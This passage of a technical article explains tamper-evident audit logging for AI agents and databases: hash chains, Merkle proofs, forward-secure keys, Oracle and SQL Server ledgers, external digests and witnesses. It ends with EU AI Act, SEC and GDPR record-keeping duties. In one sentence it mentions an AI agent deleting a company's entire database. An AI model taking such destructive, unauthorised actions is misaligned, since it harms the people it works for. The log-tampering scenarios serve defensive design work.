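In the shop's database, `refund_app` can't read the audit table, so it can't look up the previous hash. A trigger function that runs with the owner's rights could look it up instead. It would lock a one-row table containing the latest hash, compute the new one and hold the lock until the transaction commits. Other refunds would wait for the lock. A small shop wouldn't notice the delay, but a service with thousands of agents might.

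Alternatively, a background job could collect the committed rows every few seconds and chain them in a batch. It would have to put the hashes in a second insert-only table, because it can't update the original rows. It also couldn't rely on row numbers alone, since row 208 may commit before row 207. This design keeps refunds fast, but someone could alter a new row in the seconds before the job reaches it.

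### Merkle trees

A hash chain is inefficient for checking one old record. To connect a refund from March to the latest hash, a reviewer must work through every record since. Crosby and Wallach calculated that for a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million, she would need 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes of data.

A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash, the root, is left. Suppose five more refunds, for £8, £15, £30, £5 and £20, follow the first three. The toy function can combine each pair as (7 × left + right) mod 101.

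```
                       75
             /                   \
           41                     91
        /      \               /      \
      23        82           34        55
     /  \      /  \         /  \      /  \
   12    40  25    8      15    30   5    20
```

The accountant has only the root, 75. To prove that the second refund was £40, the shop sends her its amount and position with three other numbers: 12, 82 and 91. She climbs from the refund to the root:

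```
7 × 12 + 40 = 124, remainder 23
7 × 23 + 82 = 243, remainder 41
7 × 41 + 91 = 378, remainder 75
```

If the shop claimed £4 instead, the same steps would give 88, 92 and 28, and 28 doesn't match the root she holds. She doesn't need the other six refunds. In this toy version, one of the three numbers in the proof is a neighbouring refund's amount. But a real tree hashes every record before pairing it, so the proof contains only fingerprints of other customers' records.

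Each extra level doubles the number of records a tree can cover but adds only one hash to the proof. The number of hashes in a proof is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the number of records, rounded up.

| Records | Hashes in a Merkle proof | Average number of hashes in a chain proof |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 500 |
| 1 million | 20 | 500,000 |
| 80 million | 27 | 40 million |

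Twenty-seven SHA-256 hashes take up 864 bytes, but the complete proof in Crosby and Wallach's prototype took up about 3,100 bytes for 80 million events, partly because a proof can contain up to twice as many hashes as the tree has levels. The prototype could add 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if another machine produced the digital signatures.

How a Merkle tree is built affects its security. Crosby and Wallach put a 0 before the data when they hash a record and a 1 when they hash a pair. Without such a marker, a forger could present two joined hashes as a record. When the number of records isn't a power of two, Crosby and Wallach leave the spare places empty, while the Flight Recorder repeats the last entry. Repetition alone would give the lists £12, £40, £25 and £12, £40, £25, £25 the same root, so a forger could add a duplicate refund without changing the root.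 The Flight Recorder's events have sequence numbers, which would make the duplicate obvious to anyone who checked them.

A tree can also help a reviewer search the log. Crosby and Wallach describe a version in which each node stores a summary of everything below it, such as the largest transaction, and the hashes cover these summaries. Suppose the accountant asks for all refunds over £30. The right half of the tree has a maximum of £30, so the shop can leave it out of the answer, along with the pair containing £25 and £8. She receives the £40 refund with evidence that the log contains no others over £30. That evidence depends on someone checking that the shop computed the summaries correctly.

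### Proving that a later log extends an earlier one

The proof for the £40 refund is what Crosby and Wallach call a membership proof. It shows that a record is in the log that produced a particular root, but not that this log extends the one the accountant saw before.

Suppose the accountant receives one root at noon, after three refunds, and another at 5 p.m., after seven. With empty places counted as 0, the toy roots are 29 and 55. If the shop changes a £40 refund to £4 in between, the afternoon root is 8 instead of 55. The shop can then give her a valid membership proof that the log behind root 8 contains a £4 refund. If she checked only that proof, she would not detect the change.

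She should ask for an incremental proof, which shows that the first three records at 5 p.m. are the same three as at noon. An honest shop would send five numbers: 23 for the first two refunds together, 25 and 8 for the third and fourth, 34 for the fifth and sixth together, and 5 for the seventh. She then recomputes both roots from these numbers.

| Part of the tree | At noon | At 5 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
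| Records 1–2 | 23 | 23 |
| Records 3–4 | 7 × 25 + 0 gives 74 | 7 × 25 + 8 gives 82 |
| Records 1–4 | 7 × 23 + 74 gives 33 | 7 × 23 + 82 gives 41 |
| Records 5–8 | Empty, 0 | 7 × 34 + 35 gives 71 |
| Root | 7 × 33 + 0 gives 29 | 7 × 41 + 71 gives 55 |

The 35 in the right-hand column comes from the seventh refund and the empty place beside it (7 × 5 + 0). Both columns use the same 23 and 25, so the first three records must be the same in both logs. A shop that had changed £40 to £4 would need one set of numbers that led to both 29 and 8, which it could find for the toy function but not for SHA-256.

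Incremental proofs don't stop a shop from keeping two logs and showing one to the accountant and the other to the payment company. Each log could grow consistently from noon to evening. The two outsiders would discover the difference only if they compared roots.

Crosby and Wallach allow auditors to check a random selection of roots instead of all of them, as long as every root has some chance of being picked. If an accountant checks one in ten of a shop's roots, a single alteration has a 90% chance of escaping her. But a shop that tampered 50 times would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of escaping detection entirely. Random checks therefore work well against habitual fraud but will probably miss a single altered refund, which is the more likely case in a dispute.

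### Keys that the recorder erases

A secret key can stop an intruder from recomputing the chain. The recorder can attach a message authentication code (MAC) to each row, which is a hash that also depends on the key. Someone who can edit the table but doesn't know the key can't forge a MAC. However, the recorder needs the key to compute MACs, so an intruder who takes over its machine will find the key there.

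If an intruder takes over the recorder at 11:00, forward integrity still protects the entries written before then. Cryptographers worked out the idea in the late 1990s, and the first version of Bellare and Yee's *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001) dates from 1998. In Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, the recorder uses each key for one entry, hashes it to get the next key, and irretrievably erases the old one. A trusted machine elsewhere has the starting key and can derive all the others.

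| Entry | Key | Position of an intruder who arrives at 11:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10, £12 | A1, already gone | Cannot forge its MAC |
| 10:25, £40 | A2 = H(A1), already gone | Cannot forge its MAC |
| 11:40, £25 | A3 = H(A2), still in memory | Can write any amount with a valid MAC |

The intruder has A3 but can't compute A2 from it, because the hash function is one-way. Schneier and Kelsey also derive an encryption key for each entry from these keys, so he can't read the earlier entries either.

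As with the Flight Recorder, nobody can trust entries made after the break-in, including the one at 11:40. In their journal article *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), Schneier and Kelsey likewise claim to protect only entries made before a break-in. They also point out that cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent it, and that prevention requires write-once storage or a paper printout. The investigator Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

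Ma and Tsudik found two weaknesses in the scheme, one of which is truncation. The intruder can delete the 10:25 entry, and the trusted machine may not detect the deletion. He can't write a replacement, because the next valid entry would need A2, so the log has to show no activity after 09:10. That gap might look suspicious for a busy refund agent, but a recorder that writes only when something happens may well write nothing for hours.

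The other weakness appears when a reviewer asks the trusted machine to check only the latest MAC. The intruder can change £40 to £4, recompute the toy chain as 12, 88 and 35, and use A3 to make a valid MAC for 35, which passes the check. The MAC on the altered entry still belongs to the old hash, 23, so checking every MAC would expose the change. Ma and Tsudik's own design combines all the MACs or signatures into one running value, from which an intruder can't remove a single entry's contribution. This makes truncation detectable, but checking one entry requires verifying the whole log, unless the recorder also keeps the individual signatures and takes extra precautions.

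Forward integrity suits an honest shop that might be broken into. It gives little protection against a dishonest shop that has the starting key, so the accountant should hold that key. It is also hard to guarantee that keys are erased on a rented server, because the host administrator may be able to copy the machine's memory. A copy made at 09:00 that included key A1 would let the administrator forge the whole day's entries.

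### Oracle's blockchain tables

Oracle builds a hash chain into its database with a feature called a blockchain table. It works like the immutable table, with the same rules on dropping tables and deleting rows, but adds hashes. Despite the name, there is no network of independent computers with their own copies. One organisation runs the database. A small version for the shop would look like this:

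```sql
CREATE BLOCKCHAIN TABLE refund_log (
    order_no NUMBER,
    amount   NUMBER(10,2)
)
NO DROP UNTIL 365 DAYS IDLE
NO DELETE UNTIL 365 DAYS AFTER INSERT
HASHING USING "SHA2_512" VERSION "v1";
```

The last line names the hash function, which is in the same family as SHA-256 but has a longer output, and the version of the row format. According to Oracle, naming them keeps the table from getting a different default when someone replicates it to a later release. This is sensible because hash functions can become less secure over time. Schneier and Kelsey suggested SHA-1 in 1998, and in 2017 researchers published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

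When the shop's application commits a refund, Oracle hashes the row's contents together with the previous row's hash and stores the result in a hidden column, without requiring any change to the application. In the hash input, Oracle puts a header before each column's value so that `5531` and `40` don't run together.

Oracle avoids long queues of writers by maintaining 32 chains for each table, or 32 per server when several servers run one database. Each row links only to the previous row on its own chain. The shop's three refunds could therefore be on three different chains, and none of their hashes would cover another refund. Each chain also has its own last row, so anyone who keeps hashes for later comparison must save the latest one from every chain.

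To check the table, a reviewer runs the `VERIFY_ROWS` procedure, which recomputes the hashes for a chosen period. It raises an error if the chain is broken and otherwise returns the number of rows it verified. She should compare that number with her own count, because a truncated chain has fewer rows but no broken links.

These checks can expose an edit that a host administrator makes directly in the database files. But computing the hashes requires no secret, and Oracle supplies a function that returns the bytes that go into each one, so an administrator skilled enough to edit the files could in principle also recompute the later hashes on that chain. Oracle advises customers to copy the hashes regularly to a place their database administrators can't reach.

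A user can also sign a row with a private key that the database doesn't hold. If the shop's manager signed her approval of a refund, an administrator could rewrite the entire chain but couldn't produce her signature on a different amount. She has to sign after Oracle hashes the row, so the hash doesn't cover her signature. A reviewer who checks only the hashes might not notice if someone removed it, and should use `VERIFY_ROWS` to check signatures too.

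According to Oracle, a blockchain table becomes a regular table when it is exported and imported elsewhere. A developer who moves the shop to a new server this way could unintentionally make the audit table editable. The shop should verify the old table and save its final hashes before the move, then create a new blockchain table on the new server.

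## Digests, copies and witnesses outside the administrator's control

If a superuser changes £40 to £4 and recomputes the toy chain, the altered table ends in 35 instead of the 85 that the accountant received at noon. To hide the change, he'd also have to replace the number in her mailbox.

A digest is a hash that represents the whole audit trail at one moment. Anchoring means placing a digest where the trail's operator can't alter it. This exposes an alteration to the trail only if the digest was anchored beforehand and someone compares it with the trail afterwards.

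### SQL Server's ledger from end to end

Microsoft builds anchoring into SQL Server and its cloud version, Azure SQL, through the ledger feature. Antonopoulos, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *SQL Ledger*, presented the design to database researchers. A small version of the shop's audit table would look like this:

```sql
CREATE TABLE dbo.RefundEvents (
    EventRef  uniqueidentifier NOT NULL,
    EventType varchar(30) NOT NULL,
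    OrderNo   int,
    Amount    decimal(10,2)
)
WITH (LEDGER = ON (APPEND_ONLY = ON));
```

A developer who leaves `APPEND_ONLY` out of the last line gets an updatable ledger table. There, a command to change £40 to £4 succeeds, and the database moves the £40 version to a history table. This suits the shop's orders, which have to change, but in an audit trail it would mislead anyone who read only the main table.

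In the append-only table, the same command fails, even for an administrator. DZone, a site for programmers, shows the error message: "Deletes are not allowed on append-only ledger tables." According to Microsoft's *Ledger considerations and limitations*, nobody can truncate the table either, and dropping it only renames and hides it, so the rows stay available for checking. Nobody can convert an existing table into a ledger table, so the shop would have to copy its old rows into a new one, which would protect them only from the day of the copy.

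When the application commits a refund, the database does the following:

1. It hashes the rows the transaction changed and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, whose root stands for the transaction.
2. It combines many transactions in a second Merkle tree, whose root stands for a block.
3. It hashes that root together with the previous block's root, so the blocks form a chain.
4. It publishes the hash of the latest block outside the database. This is the digest, and it covers every ledger table in the database.

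When automatic storage is on, the database generates a digest every 30 seconds unless no transactions have taken place. Customers can store the digests in Azure Blob Storage under an immutability policy, on their own write-once devices, or in Azure Confidential Ledger, a separate service with hardware protection. Microsoft recommends Confidential Ledger to customers who worry about what privileged administrators could do to the digests.

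To verify the tables, a reviewer supplies one or more old digests. The database recomputes the hashes from the current rows, compares them with the digests and reports any inconsistencies. Suppose the host administrator edits the database files to change £40 to £4, then recomputes the hashes from that row onward. Microsoft's ledger can detect this but not prevent it. If digests were sent outside the administrator's control at 10:25:00 and 10:25:30, the first still matches because it covers only earlier rows, but the second doesn't. The reviewer can tell that the altered row was originally written in those 30 seconds, but not when it was altered.

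None of this happens unless somebody runs the verification. In *Why ledger verification is non-negotiable*, a post on Microsoft's own blog, Vanhove (2026) writes that many customers create ledger tables and never verify them. One reason may be the computation required. The blog Born SQL calls verification resource-intensive because the database has to recompute every hash.

Vanhove's published script also begins by looking up the digest locations in the database. That is convenient for routine checks, but a reviewer who suspects the administrator should use digests she has kept herself. She should also restore a backup to a server she controls and run the check there, since someone who can edit the database files may be able to replace the program that checks them.

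The hashing slows the database down somewhat, though a shop that issues three refunds in a morning won't notice. *GlassDB* (2022), a paper presenting a competing system, rates the ledger's throughput (queries completed per second) as medium, its own as high and that of blockchains as low. The paper isn't a neutral source, and its three-point scale is too coarse for planning, so a busy company would learn more by timing its own workload with the ledger on and off.

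### The exposure window

Suppose the shop sends the accountant a digest every hour, and an administrator alters the £40 refund at 10:40.

| Time | Event | Latest hash in the table | Digest sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | £12 refund | 12 | |
| 10:00 | Hourly digest | 12 | 12 |
| 10:25 | £40 refund | 23 | |
| 10:40 | Administrator changes £40 to £4 and recomputes | 88 | |
| 11:00 | Hourly digest | 88 | 88 |
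| 11:40 | £25 refund | 35 | |
| 12:00 | Hourly digest | 35 | 35 |

All three digests match the altered trail. The only hash that covered the £40 was 23, which existed for 15 minutes and never left the shop. The 11:00 digest even appears to confirm the £4, which helps the administrator. The payment company's statement would still show £40, but no digest contradicts the new version. If the administrator had waited until 11:15 to make the change, the accountant would already have had 23 as the 11:00 digest, and the altered table would have given 88 instead.

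The exposure window is the time between when a record is written and when the next digest is sent. With hourly digests, it averages half an hour and can last up to an hour. With Microsoft's 30-second digests, it averages 15 seconds plus upload time. Either schedule is frequent enough to expose an administrator who changes a record a week later, but an intruder's script can alter a row within a second of its arrival, before the next digest is sent.

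A missing digest gives the administrator more time to tamper with records. If the 11:00 email doesn't arrive and the accountant doesn't ask about it until the next day, the administrator has had a day to make changes. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that an operator may delay digests deliberately, so someone outside has to watch for gaps. The shop should therefore send a digest every hour, even when nothing has happened. Microsoft's ledger skips idle periods, so an outsider who sees no new digest can't tell whether the database is idle or someone has stopped the uploads.

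The shop could close the window for its most important actions. Before sending a large payment, the application would write the intent row, send its hash to an outside party and wait for a receipt. That adds a network delay and stops these payments whenever the outside party is unreachable. It may be worthwhile for a £40,000 transfer but is excessive for a £40 refund.

### A digest detects, a copy restores

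A digest can't restore the records it covers. If an agent deleted the shop's whole database, as Cursor's agent did at PocketOS, the accountant's digest would show that a trail existed at noon but not what it contained. Bindschaedler and colleagues list the same limit for their own system, in which losing the stored events leaves proof that a log existed but no way to read it.

Recovery requires a full copy. At a measured 512 bytes per event, a million events take up about half a gigabyte, which costs very little to store. Complete prompts and responses take up far more, and they contain customers' messages, so the shop should encrypt the copy before sending it elsewhere.

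A copy alone may not settle a dispute. If the live table has £4 and the copy has £40, the administrator can claim that the copy is wrong. With the digest, 85, the accountant can check which is right by hashing both versions, because only the one with £40 produces that digest. The copy and the digest can also be kept in different places. The holder of the copy only has to avoid losing it, because the accountant can use the digest to detect any change.

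The outside copy also has to be append-only, or at least keep its old versions. Many replication tools repeat every change made to the original. If the shop uses one of those, the administrator's £4 overwrites the £40 in both places within seconds.

### Where to keep them

A second cloud account is the cheapest place to keep digests and copies, but how well it protects them depends on who opened it. A developer who runs the database and also set up the second account can empty both. If the accountant opens the account instead and gives the shop permission only to add files, nobody at the shop can remove a digest.

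Write-once-read-many (WORM) storage refuses changes and deletions until a set date, but some administrators can lift the weaker versions. Like the AWS backup locks, Amazon S3 has a removable governance mode and a fixed compliance mode. Azure Blob Storage has unlocked policies, which an administrator can shorten or remove, and locked policies, which they can only lengthen. An auditor told that digests are in "immutable storage" should ask which mode or policy applies.

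Closing the whole AWS account removes its files even in compliance mode, and a dishonest shop could do that if it owned the account. WORM storage also allows new files to be added, so an administrator who altered the table could store a new digest that matches it beside the old ones. A reviewer who checked only the latest digest would find nothing wrong, so she should check the older ones too.

A timestamping authority receives a hash of the records, adds the time and signs both to produce a token, without seeing the records themselves. An administrator who fabricates records at 3 p.m. can't get a token dated noon for them unless the authority cooperates. But the administrator could get tokens for two versions at noon and later discard one, so an outsider should hold the tokens. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric seals each agent run with a signature, a timestamp and an entry in a Merkle log.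 It rejected all three kinds of tampering he tested, but he acknowledges that whoever keeps the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

Timestamps don't prevent forked histories, in which the shop shows one log to the accountant and another to the payment company. Publishing the shop's digests in a transparency log makes this harder, because both outsiders can read the same list. A transparency log is a public append-only list, usually a Merkle tree. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

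The company that runs the log could still show different versions of it to different people. A draft submitted to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, addresses this by treating the operator of an agent log as untrusted. Independent witnesses check that each signed state of the log extends the last one, add their own signatures and publish them where the operator can't interfere. Such drafts are proposals that anyone can submit.

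A much simpler witness is the accountant who receives the noon email, provided that she keeps it and wouldn't change it as a favour to the shop. A public blockchain is at the other extreme, with thousands of computers holding the list and no single company able to withdraw it.

| Place | Who must be trusted | What survives a hostile operator | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second account owned by the shop | Everyone at the shop who can open it | Nothing, if those people cooperate | Ordinary storage |
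| WORM storage with a removable lock | Anyone with permission to lift the lock | Nothing, if that person cooperates | Ordinary storage |
| WORM storage with a fixed lock | The storage provider | Digests and copies until the set date, if the account stays open | Storage for the whole period |
| Timestamping authority | The authority's clock and signing key | Tokens that outsiders hold | Low |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, unless witnesses check it | Published digests | Low, but somebody has to watch the log |
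| Witness | The witness | Whatever the witness stored | The witness's time |
| Public blockchain | The network as a whole | Published digests, even if the shop closes | Projected at $0.002 to $7 per digest |

Only the options in the first three rows can hold a full copy at a reasonable price. For the shop, the best arrangement is probably an hourly digest sent to the accountant and an encrypted copy in an account she owns. A transparency log becomes worthwhile once several outsiders who don't talk to each other rely on the same trail.

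### Why a self-held chain can hide a missing day

Help Net Security's August 2026 article *Halo-record* describes a small open-source package by Brian Kuan that records an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals. Each record is a line in a file and includes the hash of the previous line. Companies that sell agents can give the file to customers who ask what an agent did with their data, and the customers can check the chain without a key or an account.

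Checking the hash chain can't show that the log is complete. Suppose a shop's AI agent performs badly on Tuesday. The shop deletes Tuesday's records, links Wednesday's first record to Monday's last one and recomputes the hashes from there. This takes a few seconds because computing the hashes requires no secret, and every link then passes verification.

The *halo-record* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, says that a self-held hash chain proves nobody edited or reordered the records, but warns that it cannot prove the records are complete. The first claim is too strong, because an operator who can recompute the hashes after deleting Tuesday's records can also recompute them after changing £40 to £4. The page's slogan, "the audit trail the vendor runs but cannot edit", is true only once someone other than the vendor holds a hash.

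Halo-record's remedy is a witness that periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. At noon the shop's witness would store 3 and 85. Suppose the shop later adds an £8 refund, then deletes the £40 refund and recomputes the hashes. The file again has three records, with hashes 12, 8 and 64, so the count matches the witness's copy but the latest hash does not.

A reviewer who compared only the counts would miss the deletion, because the file had three records at noon and has three now. The stored hash reveals it, since the third record's hash should be 85 but is 64. The count identifies which record to compare, however long the file has grown. If the file has fewer records than the witness counted, the reviewer can tell that records are missing without computing anything.

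The witness never receives the records' contents, so a competitor of the shop could serve as the witness and learn nothing about the shop's customers except how much they use the agent. For the same reason, the witness can't restore Tuesday's records.

The package lets operators keep the witness's numbers in their own file. As Help Net Security explains, this proves integrity to the operator but not to a customer, because the operator can rewrite both files. Kuan hopes to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is correct. He describes the current users as mostly engineers and security researchers trying out the package.

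PyPI's page calls the result of the witness check a "completeness verdict", which is too broad. The check covers only records that existed when the witness last stored its numbers. It can't detect that the shop deleted a record before then or that the recorder missed an action.

### The Flight Recorder's evaluation

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a chain of this sort with a public blockchain in the witness's place. After every 100 events, which they call an epoch, their Flight Recorder builds a Merkle tree and hashes the tree's root, M, together with the previous epoch's result:

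```
R(t) = H( M(t), R(t-1) )
```

A second component posts R(t), a 32-byte value, to a small program on the blockchain, along with a pointer to the previous epoch. It posts no event contents. If somebody deletes a whole epoch, the next epoch's pointer leads to a value that nobody can reproduce from the remaining log. A third component takes an event, its Merkle proof and the posted value, and returns "verified", "tampered" or "incomplete".

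They built the system up in five steps and measured each one on a simulated agent making 10,000 tool calls.

| Configuration | Median time per event | 99th-percentile time | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions detected | Reorderings detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Structured events | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
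| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With blockchain anchoring | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full system takes 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes more than the plain log, though the paper presents the totals as the added overhead. Either time is tiny compared with a tool call that waits for a payment company. The slow events, about one in a hundred, come at the end of an epoch, when the recorder builds the tree and signs the blockchain transaction. A production system could submit that transaction in the background.

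For each attack, the researchers tampered with the log at ten positions, including its last two events. The chain cannot detect tampering with the very last event, which accounts for the missing 10%. In practice, a chain of 10,000 events leaves only that one event exposed. The Merkle trees cover it too, because the recorder has already saved the event's hash by the time it closes the epoch. No untouched log failed the check.

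The 90% detection rate also assumes that the attacker leaves the later hashes unchanged. A superuser who recomputed them would reduce the chain's detection rate to zero, and one who could rewrite all the stored hashes could also rebuild the Merkle trees. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their rates hold only under their assumptions about which evidence survives, and that detecting a log cut short after a break-in requires a copy stored elsewhere.

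To test fork detection, they recorded one history with anchoring and a second through another recorder, then compared the second with the values posted for the first. None of the ten forks matched. Without the posted values, nothing in either branch showed that the other existed.

A checker has to know which program and identity on the blockchain belong to the shop, and the design relies on a separately published, signed notice for that information. If the same identity posts twice for one epoch, the earlier post counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. But if the shop sent different notices to the accountant and the payment company, it could still maintain two histories until the recipients compared them.

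The costs are projected from 100 transactions on a test network. The dollar figures assume that ether, Ethereum's currency, is priced at $2,500 and that network fees are fixed. A layer-2 network is a cheaper system that batches transactions and settles them on Ethereum.

| Events per digest | Exposure window at one event per second | 100,000 events on Ethereum | 100,000 events on a layer-2 network |
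|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Network fees change from day to day, and the layer-2 price is 3,000 times lower only because the researchers assumed a fee 3,000 times lower. Even if the actual fee were ten times higher than they assumed, the $2.30 estimate would rise but remain affordable.

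Scheduling digests by event count is wrong for a system that records few events. The shop's recorder writes six events for each refund, so three refunds a morning produce 18. An epoch of 100 would take more than five days to fill, and the £40 refund could be unprotected for that long. At the same prices, an hourly digest would cost the shop about $20 a year on the layer-2 network, or about $60,000 on Ethereum itself.

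The main weakness of the evaluation is its workloads. The events were synthetic except in a test of recording speed, which used 38 events from a real coding agent. In that test, the full system added about 14 microseconds to the 2.4 that a plain log took. The researchers also planted one simulated incident and wrote the search queries for it themselves. A text search of the plain log for safety checks returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned only the relevant one.

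Bindschaedler and colleagues also didn't test the blockchain against signed digests or a timestamping authority. They compared the designs on paper and concluded that only a blockchain lets strangers check a record without first agreeing on whom to trust. That conclusion is reasonable for two companies whose agents have dealt with each other but whose managers never have. For an organization's internal audits, they consider a hash chain in WORM storage sufficient. Where both sides have already agreed on an auditor, they say that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler.

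## Legal duties to keep logs and to delete data

Append-only storage helps a company meet its legal duty to keep records but makes it harder to meet its duty to delete them. Even with an append-only table, hourly digests and an outside copy, a company can break the law by deleting records that a regulator requires or by keeping a customer's message after she has a right to have it erased.

### What the EU AI Act requires

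The logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or scoring people's creditworthiness, so the duties would apply to a bank whose system scores mortgage applicants. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. A refund agent isn't on either list, so the duties wouldn't apply to the shop even if it sold lamps in the EU.

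The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks and to monitoring the system once it is in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

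Two other articles set how long the logs must be kept. Article 19 covers the provider, which develops the system, and Article 26(6) covers the deployer, which uses it. Each must keep the automatically generated logs that it controls. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and at least six months, unless other EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers, although the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary lists it under Article 12. If the bank's logs are on a vendor's servers and the bank can't control them, the vendor must keep them.

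None of these articles requires immutability, hashes, signatures or an outside witness. Their wording doesn't forbid the bank from keeping its logs in an ordinary table that its developers can edit. A regulator could reasonably argue that an editable log doesn't give the "level of traceability" that Article 12 is meant to ensure, but a vendor who advertises a hash chain as an AI Act requirement is overstating the law.

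The duties also start later than the EU first planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For Annex I products it moved the start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It didn't amend the wording of Articles 12, 19 or 26, but it contains three other changes that affect logs:

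- A system already in use before its start date is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the bank launches its scoring system in November 2027 and leaves the design alone, the logging duties may never apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
- The European Commission can limit the duties in Article 12 or 19 for some Annex I products if existing product law already gives equivalent protection.
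- The AI Office, the Commission's own enforcement body, can order an operator it supervises to retain any data and documents it needs for checking compliance. Such an order could make a company keep logs that it would otherwise have deleted after six months.

### The US rule for brokers

American financial regulation is much more specific about alterations. Rule 17a-4(f) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves. Until the SEC amended the rule in October 2022, firms that kept electronic records had to use WORM storage, which prevents changes until a set date. According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), firms may now use either WORM storage or a system that can recreate the original of any record that someone modifies or deletes. Firms had to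 comply with the amended rule from 3 May 2023.

A firm that chooses the second option must keep a record of every modification and deletion, with the date and time of each and, where applicable, the identity of the person responsible. If the shop were a broker-dealer, an employee could change £40 to £4, as long as the system kept the £40 and recorded who changed it and when. Microsoft's updatable ledger tables work roughly this way, keeping old versions in a history table.

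The rule's "audit trail" is a history of changes to required records, so it needn't include everything an AI system did. It also covers only final records. *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, gives the example of the daily list of purchases and sales that each broker-dealer must keep. The history must cover changes to the finished list, but not the updates made during the day. A trading agent's abandoned plans would probably fall outside the rule for the same reason, even though an investigator might find them useful.

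The SEC guide doesn't mention hashes or witnesses either. The amended rule relies partly on a written promise from a named executive officer or outside company to give regulators the records. This promise makes someone answerable if records go missing, but it doesn't help a regulator detect that a superuser has edited both a record and its history. A firm that chooses the audit-trail option would therefore still benefit from sending digests outside the firm.

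### Standards for AI logs

Technical standards may eventually fill in what Article 12 leaves open, but the main ones are unfinished. One is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging events in AI systems. It covers the capabilities a logging system should have and a common model for the information in the log, and is meant for use alongside a risk management system. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had reached the final-draft stage, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it as a final draft in September 2026.

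Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was only at the public enquiry stage in June. According to the German engineering association VDE, the draft includes requirements for implementing logs, for using risk management to choose which events to record, and for biometric identification. It also refers to ISO/IEC 24970. This draft matters more to the bank because standards bodies intend it to become a harmonised standard, and a company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. If it is published then, companies will have less than six months to adopt it before the Annex III duties begin.

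*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a log format with a built-in hash chain. Each record is a JSON object with required fields for the agent's identity, the type of action, the outcome and a trust level. SHA-256 hashes link the records, and signatures are optional. Sharif presents the format as addressing the AI Act's requirements, though Article 12 doesn't require a hash chain. The August version expires on 19 February 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it. It is an individual's draft that the IETF has not endorsed, so a buyer shouldn't treat "follows the IETF draft" as a certification.

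The IETF draft *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) describes a format for records of agent conversations and compares the logging requirements of several compliance frameworks. Another draft on the IETF site proposes linking a user's intent to the agent's authorisation and actions, because existing audit records often capture each event separately.

AIUC-1 is a private certification standard for AI agents, written with insurers in mind. Companies that follow it log their systems' activity so they can investigate incidents and explain what happened. Certification is voluntary, but a customer or insurer can make it a condition of doing business.

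*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems share the work. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who was responsible or to human reviewers who didn't really review. Such failures are a good reason to record human approvals carefully, but the paper's reading of the law is debatable, because Article 12 expressly requires the names of human checkers only for remote biometric identification.

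### The right to erasure

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person. Britain has kept nearly the same rules, so the shop must follow them. The customer's message about her broken lamp is personal data, and so is her customer number. Prompts can reveal far more, because people tell chatbots about their own illnesses and debts, and sometimes about those of their neighbours.

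Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, for example when the organisation holding it no longer needs it or when they withdraw the consent the organisation relied on. The organisation normally has a month to act on a request. The right has exceptions, including for data the law requires the organisation to keep and data it needs to bring or defend a legal claim.

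These exceptions apply to particular data. The shop can keep the amount and date of the £40 refund for as long as tax law requires, and it can keep the customer's message while she disputes the refund. In England, a customer usually has six years to sue over a broken contract, but the shop would struggle to justify keeping every conversation that long in case somebody sued.

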